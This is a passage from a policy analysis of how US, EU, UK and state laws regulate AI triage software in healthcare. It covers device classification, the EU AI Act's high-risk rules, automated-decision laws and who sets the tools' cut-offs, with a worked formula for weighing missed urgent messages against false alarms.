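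The class covers only software that does not mark the image or remove scans from the reading queue. The usual standard of care remains the default for every scan.

A program that also outlined the suspected clot would not fit this class. Software that selects which mammograms get only one reader, as in the Swedish screening trial, would not fit either, because a second reading would no longer be the default for every woman.

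FDA recognised from the start that a positive notification can delay the review of other patients' images, and it lists this delay as a risk. To control the risks, manufacturers must describe the algorithm, test it on important groups of patients and warn users about situations in which it may fail. They must also show that the software provides "effective triage".

The regulation gives a shorter time to review for prioritised images as its example of effective triage. It includes no measure of how long the other images wait, so a manufacturer can report the time saved for flagged scans without reporting the delay added to the rest. This may help explain why Mastrianni and colleagues found no earlier work on those delays. FDA could address this by asking manufacturers for both the time saved and the delay added.

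### Advice that goes straight to patients

The exemption does not cover symptom checkers for the public. FDA writes that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. In one of its examples, an app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose fails Criterion 3 because no professional receives the result. A symptom checker that tells a patient whether to go to hospital fails for the same reason.

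But a product can meet the legal definition of a device and still reach the public without FDA reviewing its advice. For tools aimed at patients, the 2026 guidance refers to older policies on mobile apps and low-risk wellness products. It also says that FDA has chosen not to enforce device requirements, including clearance before sale, for some functions listed in its other guidance documents. Covington criticises the new guidance for not addressing consumer tools, and Frier Levitt notes that it does not directly address medical chatbots.

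Device law depends on a product's intended use, so a disclaimer such as OpenAI's, that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, is relevant. It is not decisive, because IMDRF defines intended use as the manufacturer's objective intent, which regulators infer from specifications, instructions and other information the company provides. Under EU law, promotional material also counts. If a company's advertising invited people to ask whether their chest pain needed an ambulance, a regulator could reasonably give that more weight than a disclaimer in the terms of use.

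The disclaimer also does not cover every medical purpose. Besides diagnosing and treating disease, medical purposes include preventing and monitoring it, and a chatbot that tells a patient to watch for worsening symptoms may be doing both. It remains unclear how FDA would apply this to a general chatbot that answers medical questions among many others.

### Europe's Rule 11

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation sorts devices into four classes by risk, from I (the lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. For devices above class I, the manufacturer generally needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale.

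Software must qualify as a medical device before it is assigned a risk class. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), read here in a working draft from the month before publication, explains how software qualifies. It must do more with data than store, transmit or simply search it, act for the benefit of individual patients, and have a medical purpose of its own, such as diagnosing, monitoring or predicting disease. *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* (Sobande, 2025) found clarifications but no substantive changes in the published revision.

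The guidance explicitly excludes risk of harm as a test of whether software is a medical device. An email system that loses a message about chest tightness could contribute to a patient's death, but it is not a device, because its purpose is communication.

A router that analyses a message and sets its urgency does more than communicate. The closest example in the guidance is a laboratory program that assesses how critical each test is and automatically reprioritises the orders using patient data. The guidance treats this program as medical device software, even though it makes no diagnosis. By analogy, a router that moves messages up or down because of the symptoms in them should also be a device, but one that only separates billing questions from appointment requests should not.

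Rule 11 then sets the class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health. Separate provisions cover software that monitors bodily processes, and all other software is in class I.

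A literal reading of this rule could put much triage software in class III, because a patient with a clot can die after a wrong urgency label. The guidance is more lenient, matching the classes to the IMDRF categories and reserving class III for software that diagnoses or treats in a critical situation. Software that drives care in a critical situation is in class IIb, and triage software for less urgent situations is in class IIa.

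Class IIb is therefore the most likely classification for an imaging flag or an acuity recommender, but the guidance is not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Rule 11 means. The EU AI Act adds further duties.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would change these rules. Almost no medical software is in class I under the current wording, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, whereas the proposal would make class I the default. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025), software for "serious" or "critical" situations would still go into a higher class, but these words leave too much room for interpretation. A Commission official told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that the aim was to align classes better with clinical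 risk. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed the reform as a proposal in March 2026.

The change would probably matter little for stroke alerts or emergency acuity levels, which are clearly intended for critical situations, but it could matter a great deal for message routers. A manufacturer that described its router as being for routine messages might argue for class I, which requires no notified body, even though urgent messages arrive in the same inbox. The reform would be safer if it adopted the IMDRF rule that the most serious intended situation sets the category, and if regulators checked which messages a router actually receives.

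### The position in the United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before Rule 11 took effect, so the rule does not apply in Great Britain. Great Britain instead uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives written mainly for physical products. Under those directives, much standalone software falls in class I, so manufacturers can certify it themselves. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation, so the reform discussed in the UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* could directly affect part of the UK.

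The UK's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose, so triage software can be a medical device even if it doesn't diagnose. An imaging flag, an acuity recommender or a symptom checker sold for medical triage would probably qualify. So would a router that ranks messages by clinical urgency, though one that only delivers messages would not.

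The main difference from the EU is how much outside checking a tool needs. A class IIb triage tool must be assessed by a notified body before it can be sold in Belfast, while a manufacturer in London may be able to certify the same tool itself if it falls in class I there. The MHRA plans to raise the class of some software, which would narrow this difference.

### Similar influence, different treatment

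The table applies the international framework and the American and European rules to the four example tools. Apart from the US class for imaging flags, the entries are interpretations, not rulings by a regulator.

| Tool | IMDRF category | United States | EU, current rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging worklist flag | III | Class II device | Probably class IIb |
| Emergency acuity recommender | III | Probably a device, because urgent levels are time-critical | Probably class IIb |
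| Message router that ranks by urgency | Up to III | Unclear | Probably class IIa or IIb |
| Symptom chatbot with a medical purpose | Up to III | A device, but FDA may not enforce the rules | Probably class IIa or IIb |

The American rules can treat two programs with nearly the same effect differently because of their inputs. In one of FDA's examples, software that uses a radiologist's report of low bone density to suggest follow-up options can be exempt. If the software found the low bone density in the scan itself, it would be a device, even though the patient might get the same appointment. One reason for the distinction is that a doctor can check a sentence in a report more easily than a pattern in thousands of pixels, but the type of input is a poor measure of how much the software influences care.

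Software that predicts cost rather than medical urgency may also fall outside the law. The care programme software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied helped to decide which patients got extra nursing by predicting their costs. Cost is not among the medical purposes in the EU definition, so a manufacturer could argue that such software is not a medical device. That argument would have been weaker if the software had predicted illness, which would have been fairer to patients, so a rule based on purpose can give developers a reason to predict cost instead.

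### For and against the lighter American line

The best argument for FDA's new policy is that forcing software to list several options does not make anyone safer. If a program recommends level 2, a nurse gains nothing from also seeing level 3 displayed for legal reasons. With fewer requirements before sale, useful tools can reach clinics sooner, and developers that want the exemption have a reason to disclose how their software works. The European experience also supports some restraint, because the European Commission now wants to move software out of the higher risk classes.

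However, the policy relies heavily on the developer's own judgement. According to the National Law Review article, FDA has not explained how it will decide whether a recommendation is the only clinically appropriate one. Criterion 4 also depends on whether the software is intended to allow an independent review, not on whether staff do one. FDA accepts that automation bias grows under time pressure, but the experiments on mammograms and treatment decisions suggest that clinicians can follow wrong advice even when there is no emergency.

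The lighter approach is reasonable for a tool like the back pain program if a doctor sees every recommendation and has days to question it. It suits a message router much less well. When the router marks our patient's message as low priority, the message could sit unopened until the afternoon. A developer could still claim that the work is not time-critical, because few messages in an inbox are emergencies, and that a nurse can review any label she wants. FDA should not treat a label as independently reviewable if it keeps the professional from looking.

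## When the law treats an AI output as materially influencing a decision

A second group of laws covers software because of its effect on decisions about people, whether or not it is a medical device. The EU's AI Act and a new Colorado statute both refer to software that "materially" influences a decision, while data protection laws in Europe and California use their own tests. An urgency label can fall under one law but not another, largely because the laws differ on how much it matters that a nurse looked at the label.

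### Emergency triage in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and software can fall into that category in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated by certain EU safety laws, including the Medical Devices Regulation. It applies only if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Article 6(2) covers AI intended for a use listed in Annex III. Point 5(d) includes the classification of emergency calls, the dispatch of ambulances and emergency patient triage.

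The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets both articles. The Commission published them for consultation in May 2026 and has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a software vendor. The guidelines will not be binding, even in their final version.

Point 5(d) is badly worded. Its last words literally refer to dispatching "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", although such systems are not dispatched. The European Commission repeats the phrase when it lists what the point covers, but its examples clearly treat software that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk, even if the software performs no clinical assessment or diagnosis. An acuity recommender is therefore high-risk.

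The other examples distinguish programs that judge a case from programs that only present information about it. A program that picks out life-threatening calls from a queue is high-risk, even though a person decides which call to answer first. So is a chatbot that assesses the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service, much as Crisis Text Line's software does in the United States. A program that only transcribes an emergency call and identifies keywords falls outside the point, because it doesn't classify the call.

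Software that estimates healing times for bed management also falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category. Mount Sinai's admission model would probably be treated the same way in Europe if staff used it only to plan beds. If a hospital used it to set urgency levels instead, the model would become high-risk, and the hospital could take on the legal duties of its provider, the Act's term for a developer.

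### Human review and the four exemptions

A developer can't avoid high-risk status by having a nurse confirm each label. The European Commission writes that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose is on the Annex III list. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is high-risk.

Article 6(3) does exempt a listed system if it meets at least one of four conditions:

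- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The Act exempts such systems on the reasoning that they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. A recital explains that this means having no impact on the substance of the decision, and thereby on its outcome. A developer claiming the exemption has to meet one of the four conditions, which the Commission interprets narrowly, and has to classify the product before selling it. The Commission doesn't treat material influence as a separate test that a developer could pass with its own evidence, so a trial showing that nurses ignored a recommender would not make it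 exempt.

An acuity recommender fits none of the conditions well. The Commission considers that software goes beyond a narrow procedural task if it attaches a score or ranking to data, and beyond a preparatory task if it gives a specific recommendation about a case.

A product like KATE, which alerts the nurse if a different level may fit better, would probably fail the second condition too. Its developer seems to have a better argument here than under the first, and could argue that the nurse has already done the triage and the software only improves it. But the draft limits improvement to refining a result, for example by making a text clearer, and excludes software that proposes a substantially different one. An alert that moves our patient from level 3 to level 2 changes where and when she gets care, so it is probably a substantially different result.

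Splitting the product into separate programs doesn't help either, because the Commission would assess the combination as a single system. An example is a product in which one program extracts symptoms, a second scores them and a third sorts the queue.

### Whether profiling closes the exemption

Even a system that meets one of the conditions loses the exemption if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their health. According to the European Commission, the evaluation must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement, so simply grouping people by age or sex isn't necessarily profiling.

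The table applies this definition to five invented outputs in an emergency department.

| Output | Evaluates a person? | Could be exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| A recommended urgency level | Yes, the patient's health | No |
| A predicted risk of intensive care | Yes, the patient's health | No |
| Vital signs and medicines gathered on one screen | No | Yes |
| Patients listed by arrival time | No | Yes |
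| A report comparing each nurse's triage decisions with past patterns | Yes, the nurse's work | No |

The third row is similar to an example from the Commission, in which a display shows rescuers the location and body temperature of casualties. The Commission considers the display exempt because it presents these facts without evaluating them for triage. The last row follows from a hiring example, in which software that checks recruiters' decisions loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters. A hospital could avoid losing the exemption this way by checking triage decisions across the whole department without assessing individual nurses.

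So the profiling exception means that almost no urgency label for an identifiable patient can qualify for the exemption. This is an inference from the definition, since the Commission doesn't mention profiling in its emergency triage examples. The Commission rarely needs to mention it, because software that judges a patient's urgency will normally fail all of the exemption's four conditions.

### Messages that are not emergency calls

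The profiling exception can't make software high-risk under Annex III if the software's purpose isn't listed there. This matters for a clinic's message router because the European Commission bases its interpretation of "emergency calls" on communications with an official emergency call centre, which a clinic's portal is not. The Commission also treats software that schedules medical appointments as outside point 5(d), reasoning that scheduling does not relate to life-threatening emergencies.

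A message about chest tightness may well relate to an emergency. A developer that advertised its router as a way to find emergencies in an inbox would struggle to deny that the product does emergency triage. A competitor that told patients to call an ambulance in an emergency, and described its router as a tool for routine messages, would have a good chance of staying outside the point on emergency triage, even though clinics using either router would receive the same message.

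Device law narrows this gap. The European Commission confirms that a product is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act only if it needs a third-party assessment. A router that ranks messages by symptoms is probably a class IIa or IIb device under current rules, so it needs this assessment and is high-risk under that article. If the proposed reform of device law moved such routers to class I, they would lose their high-risk status unless a regulator decided that they do emergency triage.

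Software that selects patients for a care programme could also be high-risk under point 5(a) of Annex III, which covers AI that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential public services, including healthcare. This could apply to a public health service that chose patients by predicted cost, even if the software were not a medical device. A private hospital acting on its own behalf would not be covered.

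If a company's marketing presents a general-purpose chatbot as suitable for a high-risk use, the European Commission does not accept a clause in the terms of service that excludes that use. OpenAI's disclaimer alone would therefore not determine whether its chatbot is high-risk. But the chatbots in the emergency examples work in medical institutions or crisis services, so one that advises a woman at home would more likely be high-risk as a medical device, if it is high-risk at all.

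### Two routes and two dates

A developer whose triage software is a medical device that needs outside assessment has to comply with both device law and the AI Act, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) confirms. The two laws run only partly in parallel, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection.

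Within the AI Act, however, the two routes to high-risk status are closer to alternatives. Under the draft guidelines, Article 6(1) covers an emergency triage system that meets its conditions, and point 5(d) applies otherwise. The route determines when the duties begin, and the Omnibus has postponed both dates.

| Route | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, including emergency triage software outside Article 6(1) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
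| Article 6(1), including medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

An acuity recommender in class IIb would therefore have eight months longer to comply than one that is not a device. This makes some sense because device law already applies to the class IIb product.

The rules will also take time to apply to software that hospitals already use. Systems on the market before the high-risk rules apply need to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

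### Colorado's test

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189), which replaced a broader 2024 AI law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it in a lawsuit brought by xAI. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026), the Act covers technology that processes personal data to produce outputs such as scores or rankings, if these materially influence a "consequential decision". In healthcare, this means one that significantly affects a person's access to services or the terms on which they get them.

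An output materially influences a decision if it affects the outcome and is more than a "de minimis", or negligible, factor. The definition, quoted in the National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026), includes influence by ranking, scoring, recommending and classifying. On its face, this fits an urgency label well.

Proving what influenced a decision is difficult, so the state attorney general proposed a presumption in August 2026. Software output would be presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it ranked or scored the person, the decision-maker saw it or received information that the software had screened, and the decision was consistent with the output. An organisation could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output.

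A presumption like this will overcount the AI's influence. In the Swedish ambulance trial, every decision that matched the visible score would pass the consistency test, but up to two-thirds of those decisions might have been the same with the score hidden. Some overcounting is acceptable in a rule that doesn't require a randomised trial, especially since an organisation can avoid the presumption by having staff decide first.

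The presumption works less well for a message that nobody opens, since an organisation can also rebut it by showing that the decision-maker did not view the output. If our patient's message sits in a low-priority inbox, the duty nurse has seen neither the message nor its label, because the label sent the message there. The final rules should make clear that organisations cannot use this defence when the software determines what staff see.

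### Exclusions and exemptions in Colorado

A router's developer could also rely on the proposed rules' list of excluded functions, which includes routing, scheduling and customer-service triage, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). These exclusions are sensible for software that sends billing questions to the billing office. But a router that sends a message about chest tightness to the duty nurse is also classifying the patient by medical need, which fits the definition of material influence. A regulator should look at what the label determines, since almost any message sorting could be described as routing.

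The Act covers healthcare decisions in principle, but this question will not arise for most clinics. The Act generally exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which applies to nearly all hospitals and clinics that bill insurers. It also exempts medical devices. It could still apply to a company that offers online consultations for cash, if HIPAA does not cover that company.

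HIPAA usually doesn't cover consumer chatbot companies either, but it is unclear whether their advice involves a consequential decision. If the woman stays at home because a chatbot told her to rest, she made the decision herself and nobody refused her care. A companion law, the Chatbot Safety Act, is more likely to apply. It covers general-purpose chatbots offered to the public and sets duties for responding to users in crisis, which could be relevant to a missing suicide banner.

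Where the main Act applies, a person who suffers an adverse outcome can ask for "meaningful human review". The National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026) explains that the reviewer would need to be independent and have the authority to override the result. The organisation would also have up to 30 days to send a notice with specific reasons. This process can help a patient who was refused a place in a care programme, because she can still join after a successful review, but it does little for a patient with a clot in her lung, who needs the review within minutes.

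The rules were still in draft at the public hearing on 26 October 2026. An interim version from earlier that month kept a presumption of material influence. Crenshaw (2026) asked for a narrower presumption on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. The attorney general has indicated that enforcement will initially focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw criticises this as too vague for businesses to plan around.

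### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities list decisions that affect access to health services as an example of significant effects. The word "solely" makes the right difficult to apply, because an organisation can usually point to an employee who took the final step.

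The Court of Justice limited that defence in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a low score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The agency argued that it had only done preparatory work and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have had no effective protection, because the agency would have denied making a decision and the lender could not have explained the score.

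The judgment concerned two separate companies, so it does not apply perfectly to a hospital. A hospital that buys an acuity recommender normally remains responsible for how the software uses patients' data, and can't pass that responsibility to the developer as easily as the lender could to SCHUFA. But the judgment makes it risky to rely on a nurse's approval of every label. If nurses almost always accept the recommended level, a court could conclude that the software made the decision.

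The Court did not say how often someone must follow a score to draw strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Swedish dispatchers are a much less clear case because they overrode the score about a fifth of the time. It's also uncertain whether a court would count how often staff agree with a label or how often the label changes their decision.

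A message router is the stronger case under Article 22. When our patient's message waits unread until four in the afternoon, no human has taken part in the decision to make her wait. An imaging flag raises a similar problem if it reorders the worklist automatically, even though a radiologist eventually reads every scan. A delay of twenty minutes would not normally count as a significant effect, but a delay of several hours for a patient with a clot might.

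If Article 22 applies, the clinic generally needs suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, because the software uses health data. A clinic that relied on consent would also need an inbox that the software doesn't sort, for patients who refused. Having someone skim every message soon after it arrives would be simpler, and safer for patients.

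### The UK and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and companies can make many such decisions if they provide safeguards, including a way to contest the result. But the Act keeps tight restrictions on significant decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. Triage labels almost always use health data, so the reform changes much less for hospitals than for lenders. UK courts can take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

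California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The decisions covered include whether to provide or deny healthcare services. Software falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

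California's test is much narrower than Colorado's. If a nurse carefully considers the software's recommended level and changes her mind because of it, Colorado's definition would cover the decision because the software influenced it, but California's would not because the nurse made the decision. California also exempts most medical records and non-profit organisations, which leaves out many hospitals. The National Law Review's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's law applies to various data sets that California exempts.

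### The four tools under each law

The table covers these tests and device law. Most entries are interpretations, because no court or regulator has yet ruled on these tools under the newer laws.

| Law | Imaging worklist flag | Acuity recommender | Router that ranks by urgency | Symptom chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device law | Device | Probably a device | Probably a device in the EU, unclear in the US | Device if it has a medical purpose |
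| EU AI Act | High-risk as a device | High-risk as a device or under point 5(d) | High-risk if device law requires outside assessment, otherwise probably not | High-risk if device law requires outside assessment, otherwise unclear |
| GDPR Article 22 | Possibly covered, if it reorders scans by itself and causes a serious delay | Covered if nurses draw strongly on it | Probably covered, if a serious symptom waits unread | Probably not covered, because the patient decides |
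| UK data law | Possibly covered, as under the GDPR | Covered if nurses are not meaningfully involved | Probably covered, as under the GDPR | Probably not covered |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Usually exempt | Usually exempt | Usually exempt, and perhaps excluded as routing | Unclear, though the Chatbot Safety Act may apply |
| California rules | Usually exempt | Usually exempt | Usually exempt | Probably not covered, because the patient decides |

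An organisation cannot avoid any of these laws just by having someone click "accept". The nurse's click would not change a recommender's status under the AI Act, and it would not count as proper involvement in California or the UK. In Colorado, the presumption would still apply because she had seen the label.

The nurse's genuine review has different effects under different laws. It can take the tool outside Article 22 and the rules in the UK and California, but it does not change the tool's purpose under the AI Act. In Colorado, it helps to rebut the presumption if she recorded her own judgement first. A hospital group that works in several places should therefore have the nurse record her urgency level before the software's appears, because this helps under the most laws and may also reduce automation bias.

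The decision-making laws also all focus on the person the software assessed. A patient whose scan waits longer because the software flagged someone else's may therefore have no claim that it made or influenced a decision about them.

Colorado's definition comes closest to describing how an urgency label affects care, but the state's law exempts most of the hospitals and clinics that use such labels. The EU AI Act covers European hospitals and sensibly treats emergency triage systems as high-risk even if they don't make a diagnosis. Its main weakness concerns clinic inboxes, where a developer's description of its message-routing software can determine whether the high-risk rules apply, even when the software handles a message about chest tightness.

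## Who may set the cut-off, override the label and stop the system

A triage nurse can usually replace the software's label for a patient, but she can't change the cut-off that produced it or turn the software off. Authority over a triage tool consists of five powers, which different people can hold.

| Power | Who usually holds it now | Pressure for change |
|---|---|---|
| Permit the tool | Hospital or clinic managers, after any device clearance | Nurses' unions want limits on AI in their contracts |
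| Set its cut-off | The developer sets a default, which the hospital can sometimes adjust | A new California law will give hospitals more data for the choice |
| Let it act without a person | Hospital or clinic managers | Unions and some lawmakers want to reserve clinical tasks for licensed staff |
| Override it in one case | The nurse or doctor who sees the label | Unions want protection for staff who disagree with it |
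| Suspend it | Managers or the developer | EU law will oblige hospitals to suspend a tool that presents a risk |

The public argument is mostly about overrides. The cut-off gets less attention, although it affects every patient the software scores.

### The cut-off as a judgement about missed patients

Suppose a router estimates that a message has probability *p* of being urgent. If the clinic flags a message that isn't urgent, a nurse wastes a few minutes, and we count that harm as 1. If the clinic doesn't flag an urgent message, we count the harm as *k*, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss.

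The expected harm of flagging the message is 1 − *p*, and the expected harm of leaving it is *kp*. Flagging is better when *kp* is larger than 1 − *p*, which gives:

**Flag the message if p > 1/(1 + k)**

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The table applies the formula to a clinic that receives 1,100 messages a day, 20 of them urgent. The hypothetical router gives 20 messages a 40% risk of being urgent, 30 a 10% risk, 50 an 8% risk, 100 a 3% risk and the other 900 a risk of about 0.2%. A nurse takes two minutes to read each flagged message.

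| k | Cut-off | Messages flagged | Nurse's time | Urgent messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 20 | 40 minutes | 12 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 9 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 5 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 2 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 1,100 | 36 hours 40 minutes | 0 |

If the router assigns an 8% risk to the message from the woman with chest tightness, she gets a call that morning when *k* is 20 but not when *k* is 10.

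The formula also works in reverse. A clinic that flags every message with more than a 10% chance of being urgent is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody there has considered that ratio. In the Danish cardiac arrest trial, acting on every alert would mean about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised, which would be worthwhile only if missing an arrest is at least 28 times as bad as an unnecessary response.

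The calculation depends on the router's probabilities being right. If messages at this clinic are really twice as likely to be urgent as the router estimates, a cut-off of 4.8% leaves out messages with a true risk of up to 9.5%. The clinic chose a *k* of 20 but is in effect using about 9.5. It can check for this error by running the router in silent mode and counting how many messages with a score near 5% turn out to be urgent.

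A single *k* is also a simplification, because missing a clot is worse than missing a urinary infection. A clinic could use a higher *k* for chest symptoms than for rashes. False alarms also do more harm on a busy day, when each one delays another patient.

### Who should choose k

The developer knows how the software performs at each cut-off and has usually tested one or two of them in detail. But it doesn't know how many nurses a clinic has, or how long an unflagged message waits there. The same cut-off is much safer in a clinic that reads every message by noon than in one that takes three days.

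Managers know how many staff are available, but they also have to pay for them. In the example, a manager who is short of nurses can halve the number of flagged messages by raising the cut-off from 4.8% to 9.1%, but four more urgent messages a day would then go unflagged. The change might look like a technical adjustment in the settings. The Emergency Nurses Association's objection to downgrading patients when beds are short applies here too.

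Clinicians are best placed to judge how bad a delay would be, though they see more of the false alarms than of the misses.

Patients bear the harm when an urgent message is missed, and they also wait longer when false alarms take up the nurse's time. An individual patient can't sensibly choose her own *k*, because a lower cut-off for her moves her ahead of others. But a group of patients can help a clinic choose one *k* for everybody without needing the formula. In the example, raising *k* from 20 to 50 means that a nurse reads 97 more non-urgent messages to find three more urgent ones, and patients can say whether they think that is worth doing.

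It is probably best for the developer to publish the misses and false alarms at each cut-off and state the range it has tested, and for a group of clinicians and patients at the clinic to choose a cut-off within that range. Managers should then provide the staff that cut-off requires or argue openly for a different cut-off.

Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains that a new California law, SB 503, will require developers to give deployers documentation on performance, bias, training data and foreseeable risks from January 2027. Deployers must monitor the software's effects and act on biased impacts.

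### Emergency screening in the United States

The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) requires hospitals to give anyone who comes to an emergency department for care a medical screening examination, which establishes whether the patient has an emergency condition. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2009), the federal agency that investigates complaints, describes the examination in its guidelines for inspectors as an ongoing process that begins with triage but typically does not end there. So a hospital can't give our patient level 4, send her home and count the triage as her examination, whether a nurse or a program chose the level.

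The hospital must also state in its by-laws or rules who is qualified to carry out the examination. It can't rely on informal appointments that could change frequently. A physician or other qualified medical person can do the examination by video where appropriate, according to Davis, Haddock and Taylor's guidance for emergency physicians during the Covid-19 pandemic. CMS's wording implies that the examiner is a person, which would rule out software that screens and discharges patients by itself.

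EMTALA is less restrictive about the order of the queue. CMS expects hospitals to prioritise patients by their signs and symptoms on arrival, and its guidelines don't prohibit using software to help. A hospital does not violate EMTALA if a patient leaves of her own free will, unless the hospital suggested that she leave. If a waiting-room screen showed our patient a message that she could safely go to a clinic tomorrow, that might well count as a suggestion.

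The law doesn't apply to people who are not on hospital property, or to doctors' offices on a hospital's campus, so it doesn't cover a message router or a chatbot used at home.

### What a nurse's licence covers

State licensing laws define each profession's scope of practice, meaning the tasks that a licence allows. A registered nurse can assess a patient's symptoms and decide how urgent they are. A medical assistant, who usually has no licence, can generally pass messages on but not assess them. In practice, the two tasks are hard to separate, because choosing which inbox a message goes to can also determine how long the patient waits for a response.

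Telephone advice lines handle a similar problem with written protocols, which list the questions to ask and the least urgent advice that each answer allows. Nurses can commonly use their own judgement to give more urgent advice than the protocol sets, but need a doctor's agreement or a recorded reason to give less urgent advice. This rule suits software too, because raising a patient's urgency unnecessarily is normally less dangerous than wrongly lowering it.

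Some states have started to apply scope of practice to AI. A 2026 Washington law reserves nursing titles for licensed people, and *Sorry AI, you can’t call yourself a nurse* (Nodell, 2026) lists automated triage tools among the technologies the law covers. The law stops these tools from using a nursing title but doesn't restrict what they do. In Illinois, *HB4804* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) would put AI decision support under a registered nurse's control, but the bill's last recorded action was its referral to the Rules Committee in February 2026.

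### California's AB 1979

California's AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is the most relevant of these laws because it covers the timing of care as well as diagnosis and treatment. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the final text, which has two main rules for hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices:

- They must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs a patient's care.
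- They must not use AI to perform a clinical function by itself if the law reserves that function for a licensed person, or to guide unlicensed staff in performing one.

The law's first rule protects only a provider's ability to exercise independent judgement. A nurse who could have opened our patient's message but never did arguably retained that ability. Summaries of the law tend to overstate this rule. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that a doctor or nurse must have the final say, and Holland & Knight describe a duty to ensure that a provider exercises independent judgement.

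According to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), an earlier, stricter draft from April would have banned clinical decisions based solely on the software's output and required a professional to exercise judgement when approving them.

The second rule could matter more for message routers. If a router marks a symptom as able to wait and a medical assistant therefore books an appointment for next week, the software may be guiding unlicensed staff in a nurse's task. The law excludes appointment management, but only where the activity doesn't require a licence. This exclusion is better drafted than Colorado's proposed one for routing, because it depends on what the software does rather than what the developer calls it.

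It is still unclear which existing tools the law prohibits. The Chinese-language World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策* reports that neither the bill's author nor the nurses' union behind it gave an example. It also reports that another union filed a complaint in July 2026 alleging that a Kaiser Permanente algorithm recommended levels of mental health care without a licensed clinician's supervision. Kaiser Permanente did not respond to questions about the complaint, but said that clinicians, not AI, make care decisions.

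The law also adds less for doctors than it seems to. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) points out that the state already allowed only licensed natural persons to practise medicine.

### What nurses' unions want

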